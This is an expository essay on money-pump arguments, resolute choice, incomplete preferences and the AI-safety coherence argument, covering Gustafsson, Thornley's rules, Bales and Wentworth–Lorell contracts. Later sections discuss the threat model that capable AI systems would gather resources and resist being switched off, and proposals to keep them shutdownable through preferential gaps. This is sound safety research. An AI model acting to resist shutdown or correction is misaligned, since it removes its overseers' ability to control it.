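Gustafsson takes Separability for granted until late in the book, where he turns to resolute choice. Gustafsson thinks that the appeal of resoluteness depends on not saying exactly how it works, and he distinguishes six versions. He tests most of them on the pump in which an agent with circular preferences pays the trader to go away. (Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, later restated that pump under the restriction in the title.) He deals with four of the versions as follows:

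- On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that its preferences already take account of everything it cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. His answer to Gauthier is that, once the time comes, the alternative to following the plan is no longer never having adopted it. The alternative is to deviate, and the agent prefers that.
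- On the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate. But people who make plans can still break them. If the agent really can tie itself to the mast, that is an extra option, which the original tree did not contain.
- On the Second-Order Approach, the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, but it has a further preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson objects that the agent's overall preferences should already include that further preference.
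- On the Fine-Grained Approach, the agent cares about whether it keeps its plans, so the description of each outcome says whether it did. "B−, having broken my plan" is then a different outcome from B− alone.

The Fine-Grained Approach is harder to dismiss than the other three, because outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson responds by limiting what an agent may rationally care about. Without some limit, any pattern of choices could satisfy the axioms if the outcomes were described in enough detail. He argues that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that an agent choosing between B and A− has no reason to mind that it could have had A earlier.

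Gustafsson does allow history into the outcomes when it bears on something worth caring about. In Mark Machina's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat but prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. After the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although the only change is that Benjamin has lost a toss he might have won. Gustafsson accepts this preference as rational because the mother cares about fairness, and Abigail's getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. Whether keeping a plan is worth caring about is a question about values, and Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting preferences on such grounds departs from a purely formal decision theory.

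### Changing one's preferences to fit a plan

On the Revision Approach, when an agent adopts a plan, it changes its preferences so that it prefers to carry out the plan at every later node. If the holidaymaker plans to keep A in the Precaution Money Pump, they come to prefer A to B− and everything else on offer. They then refuse all four offers without going against their preferences.

Gustafsson accepts this. If agents with certain preferences have to adopt different ones to escape exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He responds similarly to the evidence that people don't let traders pump them repeatedly. If they escape by changing their preferences, they seem to have learned that their original preferences were irrational.

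To be safe from all traders like this one, the holidaymaker would have to prefer A to every souring of B. Preferring A to B− is enough to get through this tree, and they can do that while keeping a gap between A and B, but another trader could charge $5 for the last swap, or one cent. For Gustafsson's purposes, a gap that the smallest souring closes counts as indifference, so a revision thorough enough to give general protection seems to remove the gap.

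Gustafsson also rejects the suggestion that people merely make up their minds when they face a choice. On his account, a preferential gap is an attitude that people can still hold after comparing the options, so replacing it with a preference changes their attitude.

He also objects that if adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, then refusing the first offer with the plan and refusing it without the plan are different options. The original decision tree contains only one way of refusing. One can draw a new tree that includes both, but one can then also attach a cost to the change. Suppose the holidaymaker can change their preferences only by paying a hypnotist $50. This would leave them with the mountain week and $50, which is worse than the mountain week and $90 they would have after paying the trader $10. They would therefore not pay the hypnotist, and would face the original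 pump with their original preferences.

Gustafsson makes the same point about agents that can bind themselves. His conclusion concerns the preferences, and by Preferential Invulnerability one possible situation in which they lead to exploitation is enough to condemn them. This may seem unfair to someone who can change their preferences, or bind themselves, at no cost. Gustafsson's point has less force against an agent that just remembers its plan and acts on it, because there is no separate step for which anyone could charge. A trader could charge for refusing B− at node 4, but then refusing would no longer leave the agent with A, so this would be a different pump.

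### Keeping a plan that one does not prefer to leave

The sixth version is the Conservative Approach, which Gustafsson takes from Rabinowicz. Under this policy, the agent keeps its plan unless it prefers to deviate. A holidaymaker who plans to keep A never prefers B− to A, so the policy is enough for them to avoid exploitation in the decision tree. Gustafsson concedes that if rationality requires the Conservative Approach, both minimal precaution and the Precaution Money Pump fail.

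Gustafsson therefore argues that rationality doesn't require sticking to a plan. Suppose the holidaymaker planned to keep A and has reached node 4. When they made the plan, they didn't prefer A to B−. They presumably rejected the plan that ends in B− only because another plan led to B, which is better. At node 4 they can no longer have B, so that reason is gone. Gustafsson concludes that it isn't irrational to take B−. Doing so makes the refusal of B at node 3 look irrational, but that was an earlier choice.

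This is a fair account of why the holidaymaker originally rejected B−, but it is less clear that their reason no longer applies. If they rejected B− because it was worse than another available option, the reason no longer applies. If they rejected it because they didn't want to end up with a sea booking and $10 less than they could have had, the reason still applies, because taking B− would have that result. Gustafsson excludes the second kind of reason by holding that only the remaining options matter. So the reply works for someone who already accepts Separability, but gives someone who doubts it little reason to change their mind.

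Defenders of plans also face a difficulty, because a weak requirement to keep plans isn't enough. Broome allows people to repudiate their intentions without a reason. If the holidaymaker may deliberately drop the plan at node 4 and take B−, then taking B− isn't always irrational, and the argument for taking B at node 3 succeeds again. To block the money pump, the requirement has to forbid deliberate changes of mind as well as absent-minded ones. That is a lot to ask of the holidaymaker, who may simply find at node 4 that the sea now seems appealing and that $10 is no great loss, and it is even more to ask of Abraham.

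Saying that an agent is rationally *required* to keep its plan is different from saying that it *will* keep it. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, argues that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because the rationality of actions is local rather than global. Gustafsson reads Rabinowicz as stressing that agents can rationally expect to follow the Conservative Approach, but finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks it irrational not to follow it.

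An agent that will in fact keep its plan loses no money in the pump, because it either refuses all four offers and keeps A, or refuses both fees and takes B. If it knows that it keeps its plans, paying $10 at node 1 would protect it only against something it is certain won't happen. Minimal precaution still requires it to pay, because the rule depends on which later choices would be irrational, not on which ones the agent expects to make. By this standard, a holidaymaker who ends up with A chose irrationally at nodes 1 and 3, although they still have their booking and all their money. This result is uncomfortable for an argument whose appeal comes from the thought that irrational people lose money. Gustafsson can reply that he is criticizing the structure of the preferences, and that someone who avoids the pump by habitually keeping plans still has preferences that would make an otherwise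 rational agent lose money.

Predicting agents' behaviour depends on whether they will keep their plans. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments are usually meant to show that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, whereas people in AI safety often claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Even if Gustafsson is right that nothing requires an agent to refuse B− at node 4, a machine could still refuse it every time.

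## The coherence argument and Thornley's rule

AI safety researchers took an interest in money pumps because they hoped to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody had built yet. Their reasoning, known as the *coherence argument*, runs as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to carry out dominated plans.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not carry out dominated plans.
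3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Many of them also concluded that such systems would be *goal-directed*. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no interruptions, so they expected a goal-directed system to gather resources and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goals. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces the argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and to later work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought the case for expected utility was unusually strong because a family of "coherence theorems" seemed to support it in different ways.

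If the argument is right, no capable system will have preferential gaps. A single utility function can't describe an agent with gaps, so by the first premise such an agent would sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a kind of system that the coherence argument did not seem to account for. Like Mandler's status-quo keeper, it has preferential gaps but accepts a trade only if it prefers what it would get to what it has, so nobody can money-pump it.

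Wentworth compared such a system to a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it lowers no member's utility. He argued that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. The holidaymaker's preferences need two members, one who favours the mountains and one who favours the sea.

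Wentworth's main example of a real committee was a financial market. Traders make the deals that leave none of them worse off, so an outsider has trouble getting free money from them. But the deals they will accept depend on how wealth is spread among them, which depends on earlier deals. Two markets with the same total assets can therefore respond differently to the same offer. He thought much of human behaviour depends on its history in a similar way, and suggested that a committee may be a better model of a person than a single utility function.

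The committee also shares the status-quo keeper's weakness, as the *single-sweetening money pump* shows. The holidaymaker holds A and knows that they can swap it for B, and then B for A+. On the two utility functions used earlier, the member who favours the mountains vetoes the first swap, because it would lower their score from 400 to 300. If the committee held B, the member who favours the sea would veto the second swap, because it would lower their score from 400 to 310. The committee therefore keeps A, even though making both swaps would get it A+ and raise each member's score by 10.

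Nobody takes any money from the committee, so "pump" is a loose name for this case. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes the same distinction with an example. Someone who can swap a mushroom for a pepper, and a pepper for two mushrooms, gains a mushroom by making both trades. If they refuse both, nobody has exploited them, but they have passed up a certain gain. According to the dialogue, inferring that a system has a utility function from the fact that nobody can pump it relies on the assumption that it doesn't pass up such gains.

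Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would tend to make contracts that complete the committee's preferences. A simpler remedy is for the committee to vote on whole sequences of trades, and Thornley's proposals amount to this.

### What the cited theorems assume

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem supports the first premise of the coherence argument. He went through the results that people in AI safety had cited:

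| Result | What it establishes | What the coherence argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity | A connection with dominated plans |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other sets of axioms, which also include Completeness | A connection with dominated plans |
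| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | A constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | A constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible states of the world | A reason to accept Completeness, which the theorem assumes |

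The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, and its proof shows why Completeness matters. Suppose an agent has to choose a policy before it knows which state the world is in. The proof represents each policy by a list of the utilities it would yield, one for each state. If no other policy does better in some state and worse in none, then the chosen policy's list lies on the outer edge of the set of achievable lists. One can then draw a flat surface through that point, with the achievable lists on one side and everything better on the other. The tilt of the surface gives the probabilities for which the policy maximises expected utility. The first step of this proof fails for an agent with a preferential gap, because it requires a single utility for each state, and the holidaymaker's attitude to a week at sea takes two numbers to describe.

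Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley replied that Omohundro had overlooked Completeness, and so had mistaken preferences without cycles for transitive ones. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, its preferences contain no cycle but are not transitive.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the coherence argument himself, thought this was unfair to the people Thornley was criticising. He said that every theorem has assumptions and a summary in plain English can't list them all. He also proved a small theorem about an agent that assigns a price to every move from one state of the world to another. It shows that if nobody can profit by leading the agent round in a circle, the agent's preferences contain no cycles of a certain kind. Thornley answered that this falls well short of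 showing that the agent maximises expected utility, and Shah agreed that the theorem assumes Completeness. They largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether leaving Completeness out of the summary had misled anyone. It is easy to see how it could have, since an agent with gaps in its preferences violates that assumption.

### Thornley's rule

Without a theorem, the case for Completeness depends on money pumps. Thornley answers them with the general form of Chang's constraint, which is *never to choose an option that you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down*. This rule blocks the single-souring pump and every other pump that works only if the agent ends up with something worse than it could have kept.

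Thornley also gave a proof that the rule never requires an agent to act against its strict preferences. He made three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can reason by backward induction.

Suppose an agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. If it strictly prefers A to B, the rule forbids B. This would require the agent to choose against its preferences only if the rule allowed C and the agent strictly preferred B to C. But an agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C also strictly prefers A to C, by transitivity, so the rule forbids C too. An agent therefore never strictly prefers an option that the rule forbids to one that it allows.

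That part of the proof uses only the first assumption. The other two ensure that the rule always permits something. If the agent preferred A to both B and C, it would have known before turning A down that moving on could lead only to something worse, so it would have kept A. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger trees.

An agent that doesn't know what is coming can end up with only options that the rule forbids. Suppose the holidaymaker gives up A to go to sea, and the trader then unexpectedly withdraws B and offers only the mountains with $90 or with $80. The rule forbids both. As with other money pumps, a loss that comes from ignorance doesn't count against the agent's preferences. But such cases matter for predicting what an AI system will do, since a system that often meets surprises will often have to choose without guidance from the rule.

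Thornley himself came to doubt the second assumption for that purpose. He was discussing an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. A trader lets this agent choose between A and C. If it takes C, he charges a penny to upgrade C to B and another to upgrade B to A, so the agent ends up with A and two pennies fewer. An agent that foresaw these trades would take A at the start. But Thornley said he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know their future trades, and that there might therefore be reason to expect their strict preferences to be transitive. If so, this doubt about his proof's second assumption makes its first more plausible as a prediction about AI systems.

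### The Caprice Rule

The February 2023 rule concerns only options the agent has turned down, so it has no effect in the single-sweetening pump. An agent that keeps A at the first node has not yet turned down anything better. Thornley later proposed a stronger version, the *Caprice Rule*, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. The agent discards a sequence if another available sequence scores at least as high on all of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

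| Pump | Sequence | Scores | Under the Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | Keep A | 400, 300 | Allowed |
| | Swap once, for B | 300, 400 | Allowed |
| | Swap twice, for A− | 390, 290 | Ruled out by A |
| Single-sweetening | Keep A | 400, 300 | Ruled out by A+ |
| | Swap once, for B | 300, 400 | Allowed |
| | Swap twice, for A+ | 410, 310 | Allowed |

The agent must keep taking into account sequences it can no longer complete. At the second node of the single-souring pump, only B and A− remain, and neither scores higher on both functions. The agent rules out A− only because A was once available, but under Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability, that should make no difference.

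Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. The Caprice Rule can handle some of this uncertainty if the agent treats a trade as a lottery. Suppose the trader offers B for A, and there is a 50 per cent chance that he will then offer A+ for B. If the holidaymaker would accept that second offer, swapping gives them an even chance of A+ or B, which scores 355 on both functions. Keeping A scores 400 and 300, so neither choice dominates the other and the rule permits either. If they keep A and the trader would have offered A+, they still have not carried out a dominated plan. An agent who did not know that a second offer was possible is in a similar position. Thornley compares its loss to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

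### Swapping incomparable goods

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that it is easy to build a money pump against an agent with incomplete preferences. He argued that if the agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete the pump, because the agent has no reason to object.

The coherence argument works against agents that treat a preferential gap as permission to make any swap at any time. Such an agent can lose $10 in the single-souring pump. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule accepts the first swap and refuses the second, without acting against any preference. Yudkowsky's reply assumes that an agent with no preference between B and A− has no reason to refuse the trade, but this agent has a reason to refuse because it gave up A.

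Yudkowsky also made the better point that a rock never loses money either, since it has no preferences to exploit, and nobody would take this as a discovery about powerful agents. He asked for a concrete example of a system that steers the future effectively, avoids dominated plans, and still doesn't act like a maximiser. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. That is correct, but to answer Yudkowsky, one has to find something that a capable agent with gaps in its preferences would do differently from a maximiser.

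### Whether the rule is just another preference

Several commenters doubted that any such behaviour exists. They asked how an agent that adopts a policy of choosing B over A− differs from one that comes to prefer B to A−. In the single-souring pump they don't seem to differ, since both agents give up A, take B and refuse A−.

The difference appears when the agent faces similar options afresh, having turned nothing down. Suppose someone offers it a free choice between A and B−. Thornley's rule does not apply, and the agent has a gap between these options, so it may take either. The same is true of a fresh choice between B and A−. An agent that had filled its gap would be more predictable:

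| Agent | B or A−, after giving up A | B or A−, afresh | A or B−, afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule and keeps its gap | B | Either | Either |
| Has become indifferent between A and B | B | B | A |
| Has come to prefer B to A by more than $10 | B | B | B− |

No complete ranking of these options can reproduce the first row. Suppose the agent sometimes keeps A at the first node of the pump, where it could have had B, and sometimes takes B− over A when it chooses afresh. A complete ranking that produced these choices would have to put B− at least as high as A, and A at least as high as B. It would then put B− at least as high as B, but the agent always takes B over B−. The gap therefore affects the agent's behaviour, which partly answers Yudkowsky, and the agent need not be weak or stupid to behave this way.

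Thornley's own reply was that it depends on what counts as a preference. If preferring B to A− just means reliably choosing it, then an agent that follows the rule acquires a preference for as long as it is in that part of the tree. But one could also require the agent to take every opportunity to make B more likely and A− less likely, which the rule doesn't do. Suppose the holidaymaker has given up A and must choose between two lotteries. One gives a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of A−, and the other reverses these chances. Someone who preferred B to A− would take the first. The rule also permits the second, because it scores 381 and 301, and 301 is just above the 300 that A would have had.

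This supports Thornley's distinction but also exposes a weakness in his rule, which permits the agent to take a lottery that leads to A− nine times in ten. The holidaymaker could have done better by tossing a biased coin at the start, keeping A with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise moving on and taking the first lottery. They would then have scored about 391 and 309. A version of the rule that counted randomised plans among the agent's options would forbid the second lottery.

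The fresh choices in the table also depend on where one decision problem ends and the next begins. Read literally, the rule covers everything the agent has ever turned down, so a holidaymaker who once refused B could never accept B− afterwards. The problem of trammelling is whether a long history of such refusals would leave an agent acting as if its preferences were complete.

### From expected utility to goals

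Even if all these replies failed and every capable system acted as if it maximised expected utility, this would not make the systems goal-directed, as Shah pointed out in 2018. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Grace argued in reply that coherence arguments imply a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a more modest claim than the original one.

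Bales reaches a similar position after dividing the coherence argument into three claims and rejecting each. The first claim is that money pumps support all four axioms of expected utility theory. Bales objects that nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. The closest thing is a case in which an agent pays a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, and an AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcomes might behave this way.

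Bales disagrees with Thornley about Completeness, and suspects that the money-pump argument succeeds if the aim is to model how AI systems behave rather than how they make decisions. Bales doesn't develop this suggestion, and the choices between A and B− make it doubtful, because they involve differences in behaviour that a model with complete preferences over the same options would predict wrongly.

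The second claim is that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. Developers will certainly work hard to make their systems competent, but Bales doubts they will remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Two out of three members may prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. A weakness also does no harm unless somebody is able and willing to exploit it, and someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system can often lie to it instead. Meanwhile, satisfying the axioms takes computing power and effort that developers could use for something else, such as improving the system's understanding of financial markets.

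The third claim is that we would learn something useful about a system by knowing that it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Bales argues that we would learn nothing, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look cyclic, but it may want a banana at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that.

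Some critics of incomplete preferences use the same device against Thornley. They say that an agent that follows his rule is in effect a maximiser that cares about its whole history, much as on the Fine-Grained Approach to plans. This description fits the agent, but it would also fit one that lost $10 in every money pump it met, so it doesn't help to show that agents with incomplete preferences will become dangerous maximisers.

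According to Bales, a weaker argument survives. Making AI systems competent will push them towards acting like maximisers, mostly in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. But we can't learn anything from this unless we also know what their utility functions are like. A system that values every game of chess it wins, wherever and whenever it wins, can never fully satisfy its goal and may have reason to seek resources and to survive, while a system that cares only about its current game may not. Bales wonders whether formal expected utility theory adds much once we know this much about a system's goals.

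Later discussions on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, moved in the same direction. In June 2024 one participant claimed that an agent with incomplete preferences must either be exploitable or act according to some completion of its preferences, meaning a complete ranking that fits them. Another replied that the second possibility constrains the agent very little, because preferences with many gaps have many completions, which may favour quite different outcomes. The first claim is more plausible for a single decision than for a series of separate ones. Keeping A rather than B fits one completion of the holidaymaker's preferences and taking B− over A fits another, but no completion fits both.

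An essay posted on the forum in May 2026 went further and argued that an agent could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory without being dangerous. Its utility function could depend on what it does as well as on the state of the world. For example, developers could build a trading system that copies a ruthless profit-maximiser whenever the profit-maximiser would act legally, and makes no trade otherwise. Or an agent could be very capable within narrow limits, like a chess program that considers only legal moves. The author thought that people who worry about maximisers have in mind a particular kind, one that cares only about the state of the world and about all of it. Whether developers will build that kind depends on practical matters. It is easier to check whether a trade made money than whether it was legal, so a profit-maximiser may be easier to train. Developers could train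 it first and then train a second system to imitate only its acceptable actions. This might roughly double the cost, and it would not help if the first system was already too dangerous to train. The author also saw a risk that companies racing to build more capable systems would not pay for such precautions.

These arguments show that an agent can avoid dominated plans without pursuing dangerous goals, but they don't show that an agent with preferential gaps is safe. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule still consistently acts on all its strict preferences. The holidaymaker is torn between the mountains and the sea, but both of their utility functions assign the same value to a dollar, so they never pass up free money. Similarly, an AI system might have a preferential gap between curing diseases and designing cities. If it could do more of either with extra computers, and less of either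 once switched off, then getting the computers and staying on would score higher on all of its utility functions. The system would therefore strictly prefer both, and following the rule would make it better at acting on those preferences. A gap would remove the system's reason to resist being switched off only if it lay between being switched off and staying on.

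## Contracts that complete preferences

A preferential gap between being switched off and staying on would be useful only if it lasted. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps tend not to last, because an agent that has them can do better, by its own preferences, if it agrees in advance to fill them. Wentworth credits this correction of his 2019 view to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither Wentworth nor Soares developed the argument for over a year. Wentworth returned to it when Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems shutdownable, because the argument seemed to undermine that proposal.

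### The pizza contract

John and David share a pizza but like different toppings:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

A few times, somebody offers to replace two people's current pizza with another, chosen at random. They accept if both prefer the new topping, and otherwise one of them vetoes the trade. Considered as a single agent, the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

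John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract giving up these two vetoes. The pair now have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

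This contract can be bad for one of them. If the pair have many more chances to replace anchovy with pepperoni than to replace mushroom with anchovy, David will lose a lot of anchovy and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random device decide, when John and David sign, whether each gives up his veto. John and David set the probabilities so that they expect to get anchovy exactly as often as before. Overall, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

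Suppose the pizza starts as mushroom with probability 1/4 and as anchovy with probability 3/4. One offer will come, equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 16/12 | 31/12 |
| John gives up his veto, David does so with chance 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 17/12 | 32/12 |
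| Both give up their vetoes | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 21/12 | 30/12 |

Without a contract, the only possible trade is from mushroom to pepperoni, with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Under the randomised contract, John's concession turns mushroom into anchovy with probability 1/12. David's concession turns anchovy into pepperoni with probability 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3, which is also 1/12, so the overall probability of anchovy doesn't change and both men gain. If David always gave up his veto, he would lose anchovy three times as often and end up worse off than with no contract.

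The balanced contract doesn't depend on the exact utilities. Anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom gains from it, however much they care about anchovy.

### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if, for some three options, the agent prefers the second to the first but has no preference between the third and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, as do the holidaymaker's A, A+ and B. The sweetening test checks for this pattern.

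The argument for a finite set of options has three steps:

1. If an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, some randomised contract moves probability from an option it likes less to one it likes more and changes nothing else.
2. If they are not strongly incomplete, a utility function represents them.
3. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, since the agent has an incentive to change them. Only preferences that a utility function represents give it no such incentive.

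The first step generalises the pizza contract. The pair expect more anchovy the more often John gives up his veto, and less the more often David gives up his. If they would expect less anchovy than before when both always give up their vetoes, as in the last row of the table, they keep John's probability of giving up his veto at 1 and lower David's. They would expect more anchovy than before if David's probability were 0, so at some probability between 0 and 1 they expect exactly the same amount as before. If they would expect more anchovy than before when both always give up their vetoes, they instead keep David's probability at 1 and lower John's.

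The second step is to sort the options into groups so that the agent has no preference between any two options in the same group. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, which is in another group, and let z be any other option in y's group. If the agent had no preference between x and z, then z would be unranked against both x and y, and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. So the agent must prefer one to the other. It can't prefer z to x, because it would then also prefer z to y, which is in the same group as z. It must therefore prefer x to z. The same reasoning shows that it prefers everything in x's group to everything in y's group. One can then number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

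Preferences of the second kind can still contain gaps. In the worked example, David keeps his veto two times in three. The pair then rank both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but leave pepperoni and anchovy unranked. Wentworth and Lorell count this as maximising utility because a utility function can assign both the same number. Among the five toppings, nothing distinguishes this gap from indifference. But if a trader starts to offer pepperoni with $10, both men prefer that to plain pepperoni. If David would still rather have anchovy, the pair rank neither pepperoni option against anchovy, and their preferences are strongly incomplete again. Whether a contract has completed an agent's preferences therefore depends on which options the agent will meet.

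One commenter doubted that a randomised contract is enough, even without new options. Suppose John and David expect one chance to replace mushroom with anchovy for every three chances to replace anchovy with pepperoni. On the commenter's reading, John would always give up his veto and David would do so one time in three. If the pair start with mushroom and get one offer of each kind, they will reach pepperoni only one time in three. The commenter concluded that they miss a sure gain the rest of the time, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would have to take it with probability 1. The reply was that the argument needs only to show that some contract, not necessarily the best one, improves on strongly incomplete preferences, so that no undominated policy has them.

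The commenter's case does little damage, because when the pair miss the pepperoni they end up with anchovy, which they don't disprefer to pepperoni. The opposite case, where chances to replace anchovy with pepperoni are the rarer kind, is worse. David then always gives up his veto, but John only sometimes does. When John keeps his, the pair refuse to trade their mushroom pizza for anchovy and never receive the pepperoni that would have come next. Their preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, since they prefer pepperoni to both other toppings and a utility function can assign the other two equal utility. They still carry out a dominated plan, because they judge each offer without looking ahead.

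### Whether the members would sign

Wentworth and Lorell write that if members can make any contract they like, the only remaining problem is bargaining, and that only a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with a dominated result. In the worked example, if John gives up his veto for certain, both men gain as long as the probability that David gives up his is between 1/6 and 2/3. John wants that probability to be as high as possible, David wants it to be low, and if they can't agree on a number, they both get nothing.

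The conversation behind *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* had already raised this problem. Wentworth pointed out that members can't just maximise their total utility, because multiplying a member's utilities by a positive number doesn't change its preferences but can change which contract has the highest total. Soares replied that members also need some idea of what each considers fair. He mentioned the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it, and suggested that each player should get a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. Rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change the outcome of this rule. Applied to the range from 1/6 to 2/3, it would set David's chance at 5/12.

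The balanced chance of 1/3 avoids this dispute, but John and David can calculate it only if they agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David still thinks the pizza will start as mushroom with probability 1/4, while John thinks 3/5. If John always gives up his veto, he expects to give up mushroom often, so he will sign only if David's chance is above 3/4. David will sign only if it is below 2/3, so no contract of this kind suits them both. The authors acknowledge this difficulty and add that people with different beliefs can make bets or buy insurance, which might rescue the argument.

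Another commenter objected that contracts cost something to make, and that private information can prevent them even when they are free. The standard result is from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows the object's value to themselves but has only a probability distribution over its value to the other. The two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Either party can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and no outsider subsidises the trade. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object is transferred if, and only if, the buyer values it more.

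This is because each party gains by misleading the other. The seller pretends to value the object more, the buyer pretends to value it less, and some good trades fail. For example, suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The procedure with the highest total gains lets them trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This prevents seven of every sixteen beneficial trades, although those are the least valuable.

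Larger groups have more trouble reaching agreement. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that everyone must approve, where only each person knows their own gain or loss. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient change goes to zero as the group grows. A committee with many members, each of whom has a veto, faces the same problem.

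The buyer and seller don't know whether a trade would benefit them both. But if John and David know each other's rankings and agree about the likely offers, they know that the balanced contract is better for both than no contract. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies bargainers who each have private information about how well they would do without an agreement. It finds that efficient procedures exist if everyone knows that failing to agree would be wasteful and the bargainers think every combination of private payoffs is possible.

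What the parties exchange also matters. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the 1983 model to two different assets. When the assets are worth more together than separately, efficient trade remains impossible if one party owns both, but it can be possible if each party owns one, because each will pay a lot to complete the pair. John and David's vetoes are somewhat like the second case when several offers are coming, because the men can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni only if both give up their vetoes. The comparison is loose because the parties in the model can pay each other money, which the pizza contract doesn't allow.

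Computer systems might be able to prove things to each other that people can't. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) modelled agents that can bind themselves, and reveal verified private information, on condition that the others do the same. They proved that such agents can reach efficient outcomes even where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would rule them out. The condition matters because revealing information can be dangerous. In one of their examples, a country could avoid a war by showing inspectors how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn where to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton said that the systems of 2023 lacked these abilities. The commenter who cited the theorem expected contracts that disclose private information to be expensive.

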